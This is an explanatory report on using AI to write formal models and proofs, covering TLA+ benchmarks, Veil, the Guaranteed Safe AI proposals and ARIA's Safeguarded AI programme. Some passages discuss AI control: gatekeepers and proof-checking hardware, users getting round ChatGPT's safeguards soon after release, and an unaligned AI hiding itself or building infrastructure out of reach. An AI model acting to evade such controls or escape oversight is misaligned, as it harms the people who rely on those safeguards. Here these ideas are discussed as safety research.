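Success stories like Huang's omit failed attempts. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested AI more systematically on eleven real systems of 175 to 5,360 lines of code. They gave it the source code and a list of actions to model. The TLA+ model it wrote had to parse and run. The researchers then logged the real system's steps and checked whether the model allowed them, which they call conformance. Finally, TLC checked the model against a set of invariants.

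The researchers supplied those invariants as templates, and a separate language model adapted them to the names in each TLA+ model. The benchmark therefore tests whether AI can describe a system accurately, but not whether it can think of useful invariants. There is little evidence about the latter beyond the conflicting experiences of Huang and Wayne.

All four language models did well on a spinlock, a lock that waiting threads check repeatedly, but badly on etcd, a distributed database whose computers use the Raft protocol to agree on a shared log. Three couldn't write valid TLA+ for etcd even with three rounds of correction. Claude Sonnet 4 could, but its TLA+ model matched the real code on only 7.7% of the logged actions. When an agent that also used Claude translated the code statement by statement instead, the figure rose to 15.4%.

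That second etcd model satisfied 92.3% of the invariants, but this is weak evidence that the code is safe if the model behaves differently from the code. Across all the systems, the AI-written models broke 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties, partly because of missing or wrong fairness assumptions. Despite these faults, AI-written models reproduced known bugs in five of the systems.

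In a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, the benchmark's team reported on a rerun with eleven newer language models. Most wrote nearly perfect syntax, but they averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Scores on invariants ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

The team's explanation is that language models tend to recite textbooks. When the researchers asked Claude for a model of etcd's version of Raft, it produced one very close to the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude made a mistake in modeling how ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed programs, elects a leader. Each ZooKeeper server remembers the latest vote from every other server. If server B votes for A and later switches to C, the real code replaces the old vote, but Claude's model kept both, so it could count the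 votes differently.

The same model also left out how real servers handle messages from a later election round. When a real server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves up to round 2 and then handles the message. Claude merged these steps into one condition, under which the server could never handle the message.

If a model can reach states that the real system can't, TLC may report bugs that don't exist. These waste an engineer's time, but the engineer can at least notice them. TLC may also miss real bugs because the model cannot reach states that occur in practice, and then the engineer sees only a clean result.

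These scores are for language models working without much help. According to the same article, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the code and run tools on their own, were already strong at this work. By May 2026, Specula, a specialised agent built by the team that designed the benchmark, had solved it, with full marks for conformance and invariants on all eleven systems.

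A model can get full marks and still be incomplete, because conformance covers only what the real system did while the researchers were logging it. In one run, a lock never performed one of its actions, so they couldn't check that action. People also have to prepare each new system. Adding etcd took one researcher four days, mostly spent getting it to record its behaviour.

### The 8.6% figure

A study from Loyola University Chicago seems much more discouraging. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked 30 language models to write TLA+ from English comments and reported that at best 8.6% of the results were semantically correct. That figure is an average over 25 open-weight models, some very small, using the most successful of four prompt styles. Each model tried 26 tasks, and 56 of the 650 results passed TLC. The best of the 25, a small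 DeepSeek model, passed 14 of its 26.

The study tested five proprietary models separately, with only one style of prompt. GPT-5 passed 7 of the 26 tasks, two Claude models passed 3 each, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o passed 1 each. These passes contradict the paper's claim that models succeeded only with prompts that walk them through the parts of a TLA+ file, because the proprietary models were given a different style of prompt. The open-weight models scored zero with the other three styles, but the authors attribute at least 97% of those failures to infrastructure problems, such as TLC failing to find a file, so the comparison between prompting styles is worth little.

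*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, is more careful. On 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid syntax 87% of the time and passed TLC 16% of the time. TLC reads a separate configuration file, and a reasonable TLA+ model fails if its names differ from those in the file. For a model of a clock, the file used the name HC for a formula that the AI had called Spec. Among the three strongest language models, 64% of failures were well-formed files with names that didn't match. When the researchers told Claude which names to use, its TLC pass rate rose to 26%.

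Passing could also mean very little. Of the 30 models that passed, nine never left their starting state. A model of a lock that no thread can ever take would pass in the same way, because it never lets two threads in at once. Another nine checked only that variables held the right type of value. The combined score of the three strongest language models ranged from 1.7% to 18.7%, depending on whether the researchers supplied the names and how strictly they judged a pass.

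| Study | Language models tested | What they worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Source code and a list of actions |
| SIGOPS, May 2026 | 11 newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 | Source code |
| Bisharat and colleagues, first study | 25 open-weight models, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | English comments |
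| Bisharat and colleagues, TLA+-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and three open-weight models | English descriptions |

In the Loyola studies, unlike in everyday work, the AI also had only one attempt, with no chance to run TLC and fix its mistakes. Huang and the MongoDB participants worked in that loop, with a person who could tell the AI what it had left out. They also needed the AI-written model only to reveal a problem, which they could then look for in the real design. Neither Loyola study included a language model newer than Claude Opus 4.5, so their scores are weak evidence of what was possible at the end of 2026. The SIGOPS results are a better guide, and they suggest that the choice between a bare language model and an agent matters a great deal.

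### Veil: from finding bugs to proving there are none

Even with a perfectly accurate model, TLC checks only the numbers of threads or computers that the user specifies. A lock that is safe for two threads might fail for three. To cover every number, someone has to write a proof, usually with an invariant stronger than the property they want to prove.

The repaired lock shows why. Suppose a proof tries to show that every action preserves "at most one thread is inside". It has to consider any state in which this is true, including one where A is inside but the lock is free. B could then take the lock, and both would be inside. The lock can never reach that state, but the invariant does not rule it out, so the proof fails. The solution is to add a second clause:

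```
at most one thread is "inside", and
if any thread is "inside", the lock is taken
```

Now the proof works. A thread can enter only when the lock is free, and by the second clause no thread is inside at that point. The thread takes the lock as it enters, so both clauses remain true. When it leaves, no thread is inside, so the lock can safely become free. The argument holds for any number of threads. Mathematicians call an invariant inductive when every step preserves it in this way.

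Veil, which Ilya Sergey's group built inside Lean, lets engineers move from model checking to this kind of proof without starting again. Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues (2026) write that they developed it "out of frustration with existing tools", particularly TLA+ and the protocol verifier Ivy. An engineer describes the protocol once, in a simple programming language. If Veil searches for a violation and finds none, it turns the property into logical formulas for an SMT solver, and a person can use Lean to prove anything the solver can't.

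Lean's *Veil* explains that without such a tool, engineers often had to maintain parallel versions of a model in separate programs. The versions may not agree, and a mistake in connecting them may go unnoticed. For example, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of work on consensus protocols, reports that earlier researchers combined Ivy with Isabelle for the Stellar protocol, whereas Veil's developers verified it in one framework.

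The earlier verification of the Rabia protocol used two tools, but neither revealed the inconsistency that Sergey's group found when it redid the work in Veil.

Language models can help with the hardest part of such proofs, which is finding clauses like the second one for the lock. De Moura reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Claude Code can infer most such clauses within minutes for simpler protocols. If that extends to more complicated protocols, design models could lead engineers to proofs, as Amazon's work on Aurora's repair protocol led one scientist to proofs in Lean. According to the survey, Veil did not natively support liveness in March 2026, but the tool's package page, Lean's *Veil*, now lists proofs of both liveness and safety for Veil 2.0.

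## What AI-safety proponents expect from the same technology

Engineers who use Veil or TLA+ prove properties of protocols in which they have defined every step. Some AI-safety researchers want to prove things about the world outside the computer. Before a powerful AI system acts, they want proof that its action will not black out a city or help someone make a pathogen. If proofs become easy to produce, they argue, society could require one for any potentially dangerous action an AI system proposes.

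*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this approach and set it out in detail. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and specialists in formal methods such as Clark Barrett, so the two groups overlapped from the start. They argue that testing alone cannot justify much confidence in a dangerous system. For example, ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow the example of bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

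### What someone has to model beyond the code

A guaranteed-safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, relative to the world model, that the AI meets the specification, without anyone having to understand the AI's inner workings.

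The sorting function needed no world model because its specification mentions only lists. A self-driving car is different. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car travels at 10 metres per second and takes 0.2 seconds to react. An engineer could prove from the code alone that the program commands full braking whenever the sensors report a person within 15 metres. Whether the car hits that person also depends on the road:

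```
stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

dry road (braking 5 m/s²):   2 + 100/10 = 12 metres
icy road (braking 1 m/s²):   2 + 100/2  = 52 metres
```

The same correct program can stop a car in time on a dry road but hit a pedestrian on ice, so a proof that the car hits nobody needs a model of the road surface, the brakes and the chance that the sensors miss someone. Dalrymple and colleagues also list the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of other road users.

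People are the hardest part to model. The authors doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest defining a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but it can make the guarantee very restrictive. If the set includes stepping out from behind a parked van one metre ahead, the car in the example can never exceed about 2.3 metres per second, a slow jog, even on a dry road. It can go faster only if somebody rules out some behaviour or accepts some risk.

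"Guaranteed" therefore has a looser meaning here than usual. The paper's definition covers a proof that harm cannot happen in the model, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. The paper also calls for the system to keep checking the model against reality. If the car's wheels slip more than the model allows, a simpler backup controller takes over and stops the car safely.

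### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Two of the 17 authors, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had already gone further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues that proof is the only path to powerful AI that people can be sure of controlling. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and checking its proofs takes little effort, so people could use plans from an AI they do not trust.

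They would build the checks into hardware. A chip would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and other machines would not operate without one. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under their scheme, the design AI would produce only designs proved safe for humans, data-centre chips would run only certified AI, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof to operate. The attackers would have to defeat all of these barriers.

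In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not that the evidence would persuade a judge. He also proposed that governments outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as they do with drugs that lack them.

Tegmark and Omohundro disagree with Dodds about which steps are hard. In 2023 they called writing the code and finding the proof the "really hard" steps, and wanted humans to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping them to leave nothing out. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is true of a login screen, although the specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password. "Safe for humans", which the virus example needs, is harder to specify. Dodds puts AI tools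 for chemical synthesis among the hardest systems to specify.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) responds to the opacity of neural networks by proposing that the most powerful ones discover algorithms and write them out as formally verified software, which would be deployed instead of the networks. He says that if Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

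He conjectures that more intelligent networks can write down a larger share of their knowledge as code. Cats can't write down any of theirs, people can write down a modest fraction, and a system close to superintelligence should be very good at it. If he is right, one part of controlling AI becomes easier as AI becomes more capable.

Tegmark's evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the 2023 talk, he described a toy case in which an automated method turned a network that had learned addition into Python code, and his group proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has a perfect specification, but Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of knowledge that machines have learned better than people can code it are translators, image generators and chatbots. An automated method might well turn a translation network into a program, but nobody could prove that the program translates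 well without a formal definition of a good translation. The success rates for vericoding in Tegmark's 2025 talk don't test the conjecture either, since they measure how often AI can write proved programs from specifications it is given.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which both men signed, gives another reason for doubt. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Likewise, it may be easier to model the world in which an AI acts than to extract an understandable version of what the AI has learned. The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between fields.

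### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, turned the idea into a £59 million programme run by David Dalrymple (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow that keeps an AI system out of service until it has a proof of safety.

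For an electricity grid, it would go roughly like this. Engineers and AI assistants build a mathematical model of the grid, which people audit. The groups affected agree on acceptable risks, and the developers write these up as a specification. Other AI systems train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A small, verified checker examines the proof, and only a controller that passes goes into service. Dalrymple gives a sample specification, which in plain language reads:

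```
the chance that somebody
    comes to harm if the AI controls the system, and
    would not have come to harm if the AI did nothing
must be below 1 in 10,000
```

If a patient's ventilator loses power, that counts as harm by the AI only if the AI caused the outage and the patient would not have lost power anyway. The world model therefore has to cover what happens with the AI in control and what happens if it does nothing, and somebody has to define "harm" in terms of things the model contains.

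Dalrymple looked for early applications where this might be feasible. He wanted systems that scientists already understand and can measure, that small disturbances do not make unpredictable, and that are difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". His candidates included grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

He hoped that successful demonstrations would eventually persuade rival countries and companies to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards. For this to work, the approach would have to make humanity safe enough from rogue AI in under 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. In his simplified game-theory model, a longer wait or smaller rewards would give the players a reason to stop cooperating.

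In November 2025, ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part of the programme just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations. He thought ARIA would probably have selected no team, because he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the abilities needed without ARIA's help.

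Nora Ammann, his successor as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that £18 million has moved from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The new thesis would use proofs first to protect the systems that powerful AI might attack, rather than mainly to restrain the AI itself, as the first thesis proposed.

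This brings ARIA much closer to the practitioners. Its initial focus is cybersecurity, and in November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections now run over the public internet. Such a firewall would fit into de Moura's list of foundations to rebuild. Like Dodds, Ammann expects that once proofs are easy to produce, trust will rest mainly on specifications and assumptions. She also shares de Moura's concern with the platform, but thinks today's proof tools are designed too closely around humans. She wants something more like a database that many AI agents can write to in parallel, and that stores a theorem only if its proof passes a check.

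In the long run, Ammann still wants to bound how much more harm an AI causes than doing nothing would, and to find a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. Her list of possible applications includes power grids, medical devices, clinical trials, epidemics and the climate. ARIA also funds a team that has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry to model its supply chains.

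For a grid run by a neural network, an ordinary proof may be infeasible. Ammann proposes a certificate instead, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings, so we know it must come to rest without calculating its path. If AI can find a quantity that behaves like that energy in a disturbed grid, a checker only has to confirm that the quantity always falls. If it does, the modeled grid settles after every disturbance the certificate covers.

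Ammann expects less from verifying scientific models. She suggests that where causes are uncertain, the target may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A proof could then show that the parts of a climate model are consistent with one another, but not that the climate behaves as the model predicts.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

That gap between model and world is the main objection to the approach. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have only estimates for physical machines. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal flaws in its landing software. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the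 risk, so the proofs did not address the rest.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by another critic, puts the shortfall at "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

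One commenter on Dickson's essay called this objection unfair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to check against it, but no simulation of bodies. The commenter is right about that proposal, but in the same paper they also propose something more ambitious, an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. A list would not catch a new virus, which is what people fear AI might design, so Dickson's objection still applies to the case where a guarantee would matter most.

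In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible, as programmers do when they avoid constructions that no tool can analyse, and so need not verify whatever already exists. This is a good answer for chips and locks, but it does not help with human bodies or societies, which nobody can redesign to make proofs possible.

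Omohundro also pointed out that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Another commenter objected that nobody could use that theory to work out how water freezes under pressure without having observed water. Engineers overbuild so that effects they cannot calculate do no damage. Dalrymple and colleagues want something similar from a world model, which should err on the side of caution where it is uncertain. But engineers learn from experience how large a margin they need, so a guarantee based on such margins would still rest partly on testing.

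Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and offer three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but a useful guarantee over many steps requires a very accurate model. For a controller that acts ten times a second, an hour is 36,000 steps. If the model is wrong once in a million steps, the guarantee for that hour is only about 96.5%. To keep the risk for the hour within a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model would have to be wrong less than about three times in a billion steps, and somebody would have to justify that figure.

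They also reply that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

Proponents also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, and it would let regulators and the public challenge particular assumptions, but it would not make those assumptions more likely to hold.

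A commenter who strongly favours code that carries its own proofs raised a problem that doesn't involve physics. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, but it is far harder to prove that a series of innocent-looking requests from it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might touch. Protecting the server itself may be more practical, and is closer to Omohundro's aim. When another participant asked Omohundro whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks, a direction ARIA also took a year later. The participant replied that an unaligned AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere out of reach, and Omohundro agreed that the problem of AI hiding itself was "potentially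 huge".

Dickson still worries that, although anyone can verify a mathematical proof, the buyer of a DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether the machine is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on tamper-detecting hardware. Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open challenges.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young goes further than Dickson and calls the limits of specifying safe behaviour fundamental. Young argues, in part, that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone need not make verification impractical, since Amazon's solvers routinely answer questions from problem classes at least that hard.

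### Fisher and the helicopter

Kathleen Fisher belongs to both camps. At DARPA she led High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which put formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel, into real vehicles. Expert attackers then tried to break in, and Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter. Ammann and Dalrymple both cite HACMS as evidence that their plans can work. Its main weakness was that the effort of proof scaled poorly with system size, which Ammann expects AI to fix.

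HACMS is good evidence for the cybersecurity half of ARIA's programme. It is much weaker evidence for the other half, because the seL4 proof covers a kernel and does not model the helicopter's flight, its pilot or the weather.

Fisher's own aims are closer to the practitioners'. She spoke to The Cognitive Revolution alongside Byron Cook in late 2025, shortly before she was due to become ARIA's chief executive. She said total security is not a sensible goal, because if nobody could ever break into a house, an owner who lost the keys would have to buy a new house. She compared today's software to a house with its doors and windows open, and wants people to start by closing and locking them. She thinks AI and formal methods can also help with hardware and people, but software is the "sweet spot" where they can make a difference relatively quickly.

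Cook added that every proof depends on assumptions, and that even engineers who proved the processor correct along with the program would still be assuming the laws of physics. Tegmark, by contrast, treats those laws as the firmest possible foundation for a guarantee.

### When they expect it

The most precise dates come from Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. The other forecasts mostly depend on conditions or stay vague:

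| Forecast | Expectation | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, September 2023 | Provably safe AI becomes technically feasible | "Soon" |
| Dalrymple, 2024 | Rivals agree to use superhuman AI only inside safeguards | Under 15 years to safety, with over 5% of unconstrained AI's value on the way |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, May 2024 | AI trained on the mathematical literature reasons formally at expert level | Perhaps "in the coming years" |
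| Goldhaber and Omohundro, August 2024 | AI proves theorems as well as people with PhDs | About two years |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro, August 2024 | AI turns requirements for an industrial control system into verified software in an afternoon | Possible in two years |
| Dickson, August 2024 | AI greatly helps with modelling the physical world | Only with superintelligence, if at all |
| Ammann, May 2026 | Working tools and demonstrations, starting with cybersecurity | End of 2027, with the most important applications later |

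The forecast about theorem proving has been largely accurate. Verifying a small component in an afternoon, such as the table in ImperialViolet's decompressor, is already realistic. But an industrial process also requires a model of the plant, and the afternoon estimate excludes the time needed to write down the requirements.

Goldhaber and Omohundro's forecasts about the use of proof were less accurate. In their optimistic scenario, groups would adapt an open model in 2025 to replace flawed code with verified code, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Fisher's remark about open doors and windows dates from the end of 2025.

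Ammann gives no dates for grids, medicine or climate models. She is unsure whether ARIA should assume that frontier AI will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy AI, but her programme also relies on AI to help write the models and specifications, where mistakes are harder to detect.

Goldhaber and Omohundro also suggested a small test of whether proofs can cover physical objects: a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. One critic, who had declined to be a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would try or that the attempt would fail, with the result due by the end of 2026. One of the paper's co-authors wanted to accept. The lock is a fair test because the proof requires a model of only some metal parts and the tools that might move them, not of human behaviour or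 biology.

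## How much of the proving has been automated so far

Practitioners and AI-safety researchers want to prove very different things, but all of them expect machines to write the proofs. Evidence of how much machines could prove by December 2026 comes from benchmarks and from projects on real software. Benchmarks test many models on the same tasks, so the scores are comparable, but most of the tasks are small. The software projects are much larger, but the people running them choose what to verify and are more likely to publish if the proof succeeds.

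### Scores on small programs

In March 2025, JetBrains Research tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Dafny and two similar tools, Verus for Rust and Nagini for Python. Willison (2025) called the results promising for all three.

Six months later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested a harder task, in which the model receives a formal specification and has to produce both a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. According to *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a news round-up on the field, models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary English made little difference.

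These rates probably count a task as solved if any of several models solved it, so someone using only one model should expect lower rates. In a side comparison in the same paper, the best single model, GPT-5, solved 76.4% of the Dafny tasks and 30.7% of the Verus tasks, while nine models together solved 87.3% and 46.8%.

The same problem affects the benchmark's most striking sign of progress, a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on an older test, DafnyBench. Each DafnyBench task is a finished program missing some of the hints that Dafny's solver needs, such as loop invariants, and the model has to restore enough of them for the program to verify. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, reports that 68% was the best result in the original study, while 96% was the share of tasks that at least one model solved in 2025. The strongest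 single model in 2025 reached about 89%, so the comparable rise is about 21 points, which is still a lot for a year.

### Why models did better in Dafny than in Lean

A model has less to write in Dafny than in Lean. For the earlier loop that adds up a list, a model using Dafny only has to supply the invariant, and the solver checks the rest. In Lean, it also has to prove that each pass through the loop keeps the invariant true, or find a tactic that can prove it. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes annotations such as loop invariants as a barrier for most developers, who have never encountered the logic behind them. DafnyBench tests how well models can write these annotations.

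Verus also relies on a solver, yet its score was about half of Dafny's. One difficulty is statements that begin "for every". Suppose the solver is given the fact that every item in a list is no larger than the next. To apply this fact to the seventh item, it has to try the number seven, out of infinitely many possible numbers. According to slides from the Topos Institute, Verus needs triggers, which are patterns that determine when the solver applies such a fact. If a trigger is missing, the proof of a true statement can fail. The program also has to satisfy the Rust compiler's rules about which parts of the code may use which data.

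The comparison between languages is imperfect because the tasks came from different collections. Results also varied widely by model. On a set of 4,006 Lean tasks, GPT-5 solved 38.0% and the next-best model 12.7%.

Z3, the solver behind Verus, does not produce a proof that a small kernel could check, so users have to trust Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler and their libraries, about 2 million lines of code according to the Topos slides. That may be one reason most of the largest AI-written proofs of 2026 were in Lean or Rocq, even though models had scored worst in Lean in 2025.

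### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many files that depend on one another. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, built a benchmark from 43 such repositories, 30 of them from widely used Python libraries and 13 from projects in verification languages. They translated everything into Lean, which left no ready-made Lean proofs for a model to have memorised. An agent has to write all the functions and prove every specification. There are 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. One of the simplest, from a program that keeps bank accounts, is:

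```
for every account and ledger:
if   the account is not in the ledger
then after creating it, its balance is 0
```

This is easy to prove on its own. But another specification might require that transfers between accounts never change the total amount of money. Storing the ledger differently may make that easier to prove, but the change can break the agent's proof about new accounts, as well as proofs in other files it isn't working on.

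In August 2026, the best agent that Ye and colleagues tested completed 27 of the 43 repositories. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent, and on the hardest ones the best agent proved none of the specifications. Agents did worst on properties that involve several modules and on proofs that need their own mathematical theory. They tended to work on each specification separately instead of first building a library of shared lemmas. Agents were free to choose the code, which sometimes helped because they could replace an awkward algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. On harder repositories, however, they rewrote code and broke proofs elsewhere.

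The RAIN system did well on a narrower task, in which the Rocq code already exists and only the proofs are missing. *RAIN* (2026) reports that the system proved over 90% of the theorems in a repository released after the underlying language model, at a much lower cost than general-purpose coding agents. RAIN gives a language model better access to the repository and to the state of each proof. This fits Dodds's prediction that general models would do the proving but would still need good proof tools.

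| Date | Task | Tool | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Restore missing hints in a program | Dafny | 68%, one model |
| 2025 | Restore missing hints in a program | Dafny | 89%, Claude Opus |
| 2025 | Write a small program and its proof | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 82%, 44%, 27%, probably several models together |
| August 2026 | Write and prove a whole repository | Lean | 27 of 43, one agent |
| October 2026 | Prove theorems about existing code | Rocq | Over 90%, RAIN |

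Despite its 90%, RAIN might not beat the best agent on Vero, whose repositories have 63 specifications on average. If an agent had a 90% chance of proving each specification, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than one in 700 repositories of that size. This estimate is rough because hard specifications come in clusters, but it shows how much more reliable an agent has to be when it must prove every specification.

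### A kernel, 123 libraries and a messenger

The large projects of autumn 2026 achieved much more than one would expect from these scores. One of them verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the proof, written with AI agents, has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 27 for seL4.

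The xv6 proof's extra length is partly justified because it covers more than the original seL4 proof, which stopped at the C code. It covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, 8,725 machine instructions, and application code that runs on top. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it, and one in the formal description of the processor that the proof relied on.

Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which it produced with a verification company named Theorem, are also about compiled code. They build on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds libraries enormous numbers of random inputs in the hope of making them crash. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. Where OSS-Fuzz tries a sample of inputs, Claude proved a result for all of them up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test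 Entry Points* (2026) describes the scope, which comes to this for each of the 239:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
the program exits normally, with no crash,
memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The harness serves as the specification, so nobody wrote a new one. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a round-trip harness that compresses data, decompresses it and fails if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails establishes the same kind of theorem as in the Lean zlib experiment, but for existing compiled code. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq.

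*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used agents in November 2026 to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messenger Signal down to machine instructions. It gives the proof's length as over three million lines of Lean, while *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports about 6.5 million. The proof covers a small program that uses Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, but not the rest of Signal's library.

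To check that its system could tell good code from bad, DeepMind also put two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code (Schock, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. When the system can't prove that code is secure, such a proof shows that the code is at fault rather than the prover.

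People were still involved in projects like these, but they did very little of the proving:

| Project in 2026 | What AI produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| One stage of the CertiRocq compiler | 7,800 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours | One researcher chose the next goal and gave hints in English when the model got stuck |
| The textbook *Logical Foundations* | A verified translation of 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean | About 2 person-days of work |
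| Solidus, a compiler for blockchain programs | The compiler and its proofs | Nobody read or wrote code, but the process was far from fully automatic |
| Signal | Several million lines of Lean in four weeks | Experts decided what to prove, and people reviewed about 1% of the codebase |

Theorem, which did the textbook translation, estimates that the work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand and reports a 350-fold speed-up. Nobody did the translation by hand, so the comparison is less firm than the one for CertiRocq, where the researcher had done a similar proof by hand. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, the first CertiRocq prompt asked Claude to study the old proof and use the same technique, and Claude sometimes worked unattended for many hours. But a person had devised that technique, and without the older proof Claude would have had to find one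 itself.

Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* credits GPT-5.6 with most of Solidus, another AI system, Aristotle, with some of the hardest proofs, and Claude Fable 5 with some of the final steps. Although no person wrote or edited the code, somebody still had to run a research project that combined the three systems.

### What carries over from mathematics

AI has made even more progress in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. But as Xena points out, the code doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's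 corollaries. OpenAI never said otherwise. The share of papers with a checked main theorem is therefore below 45%.

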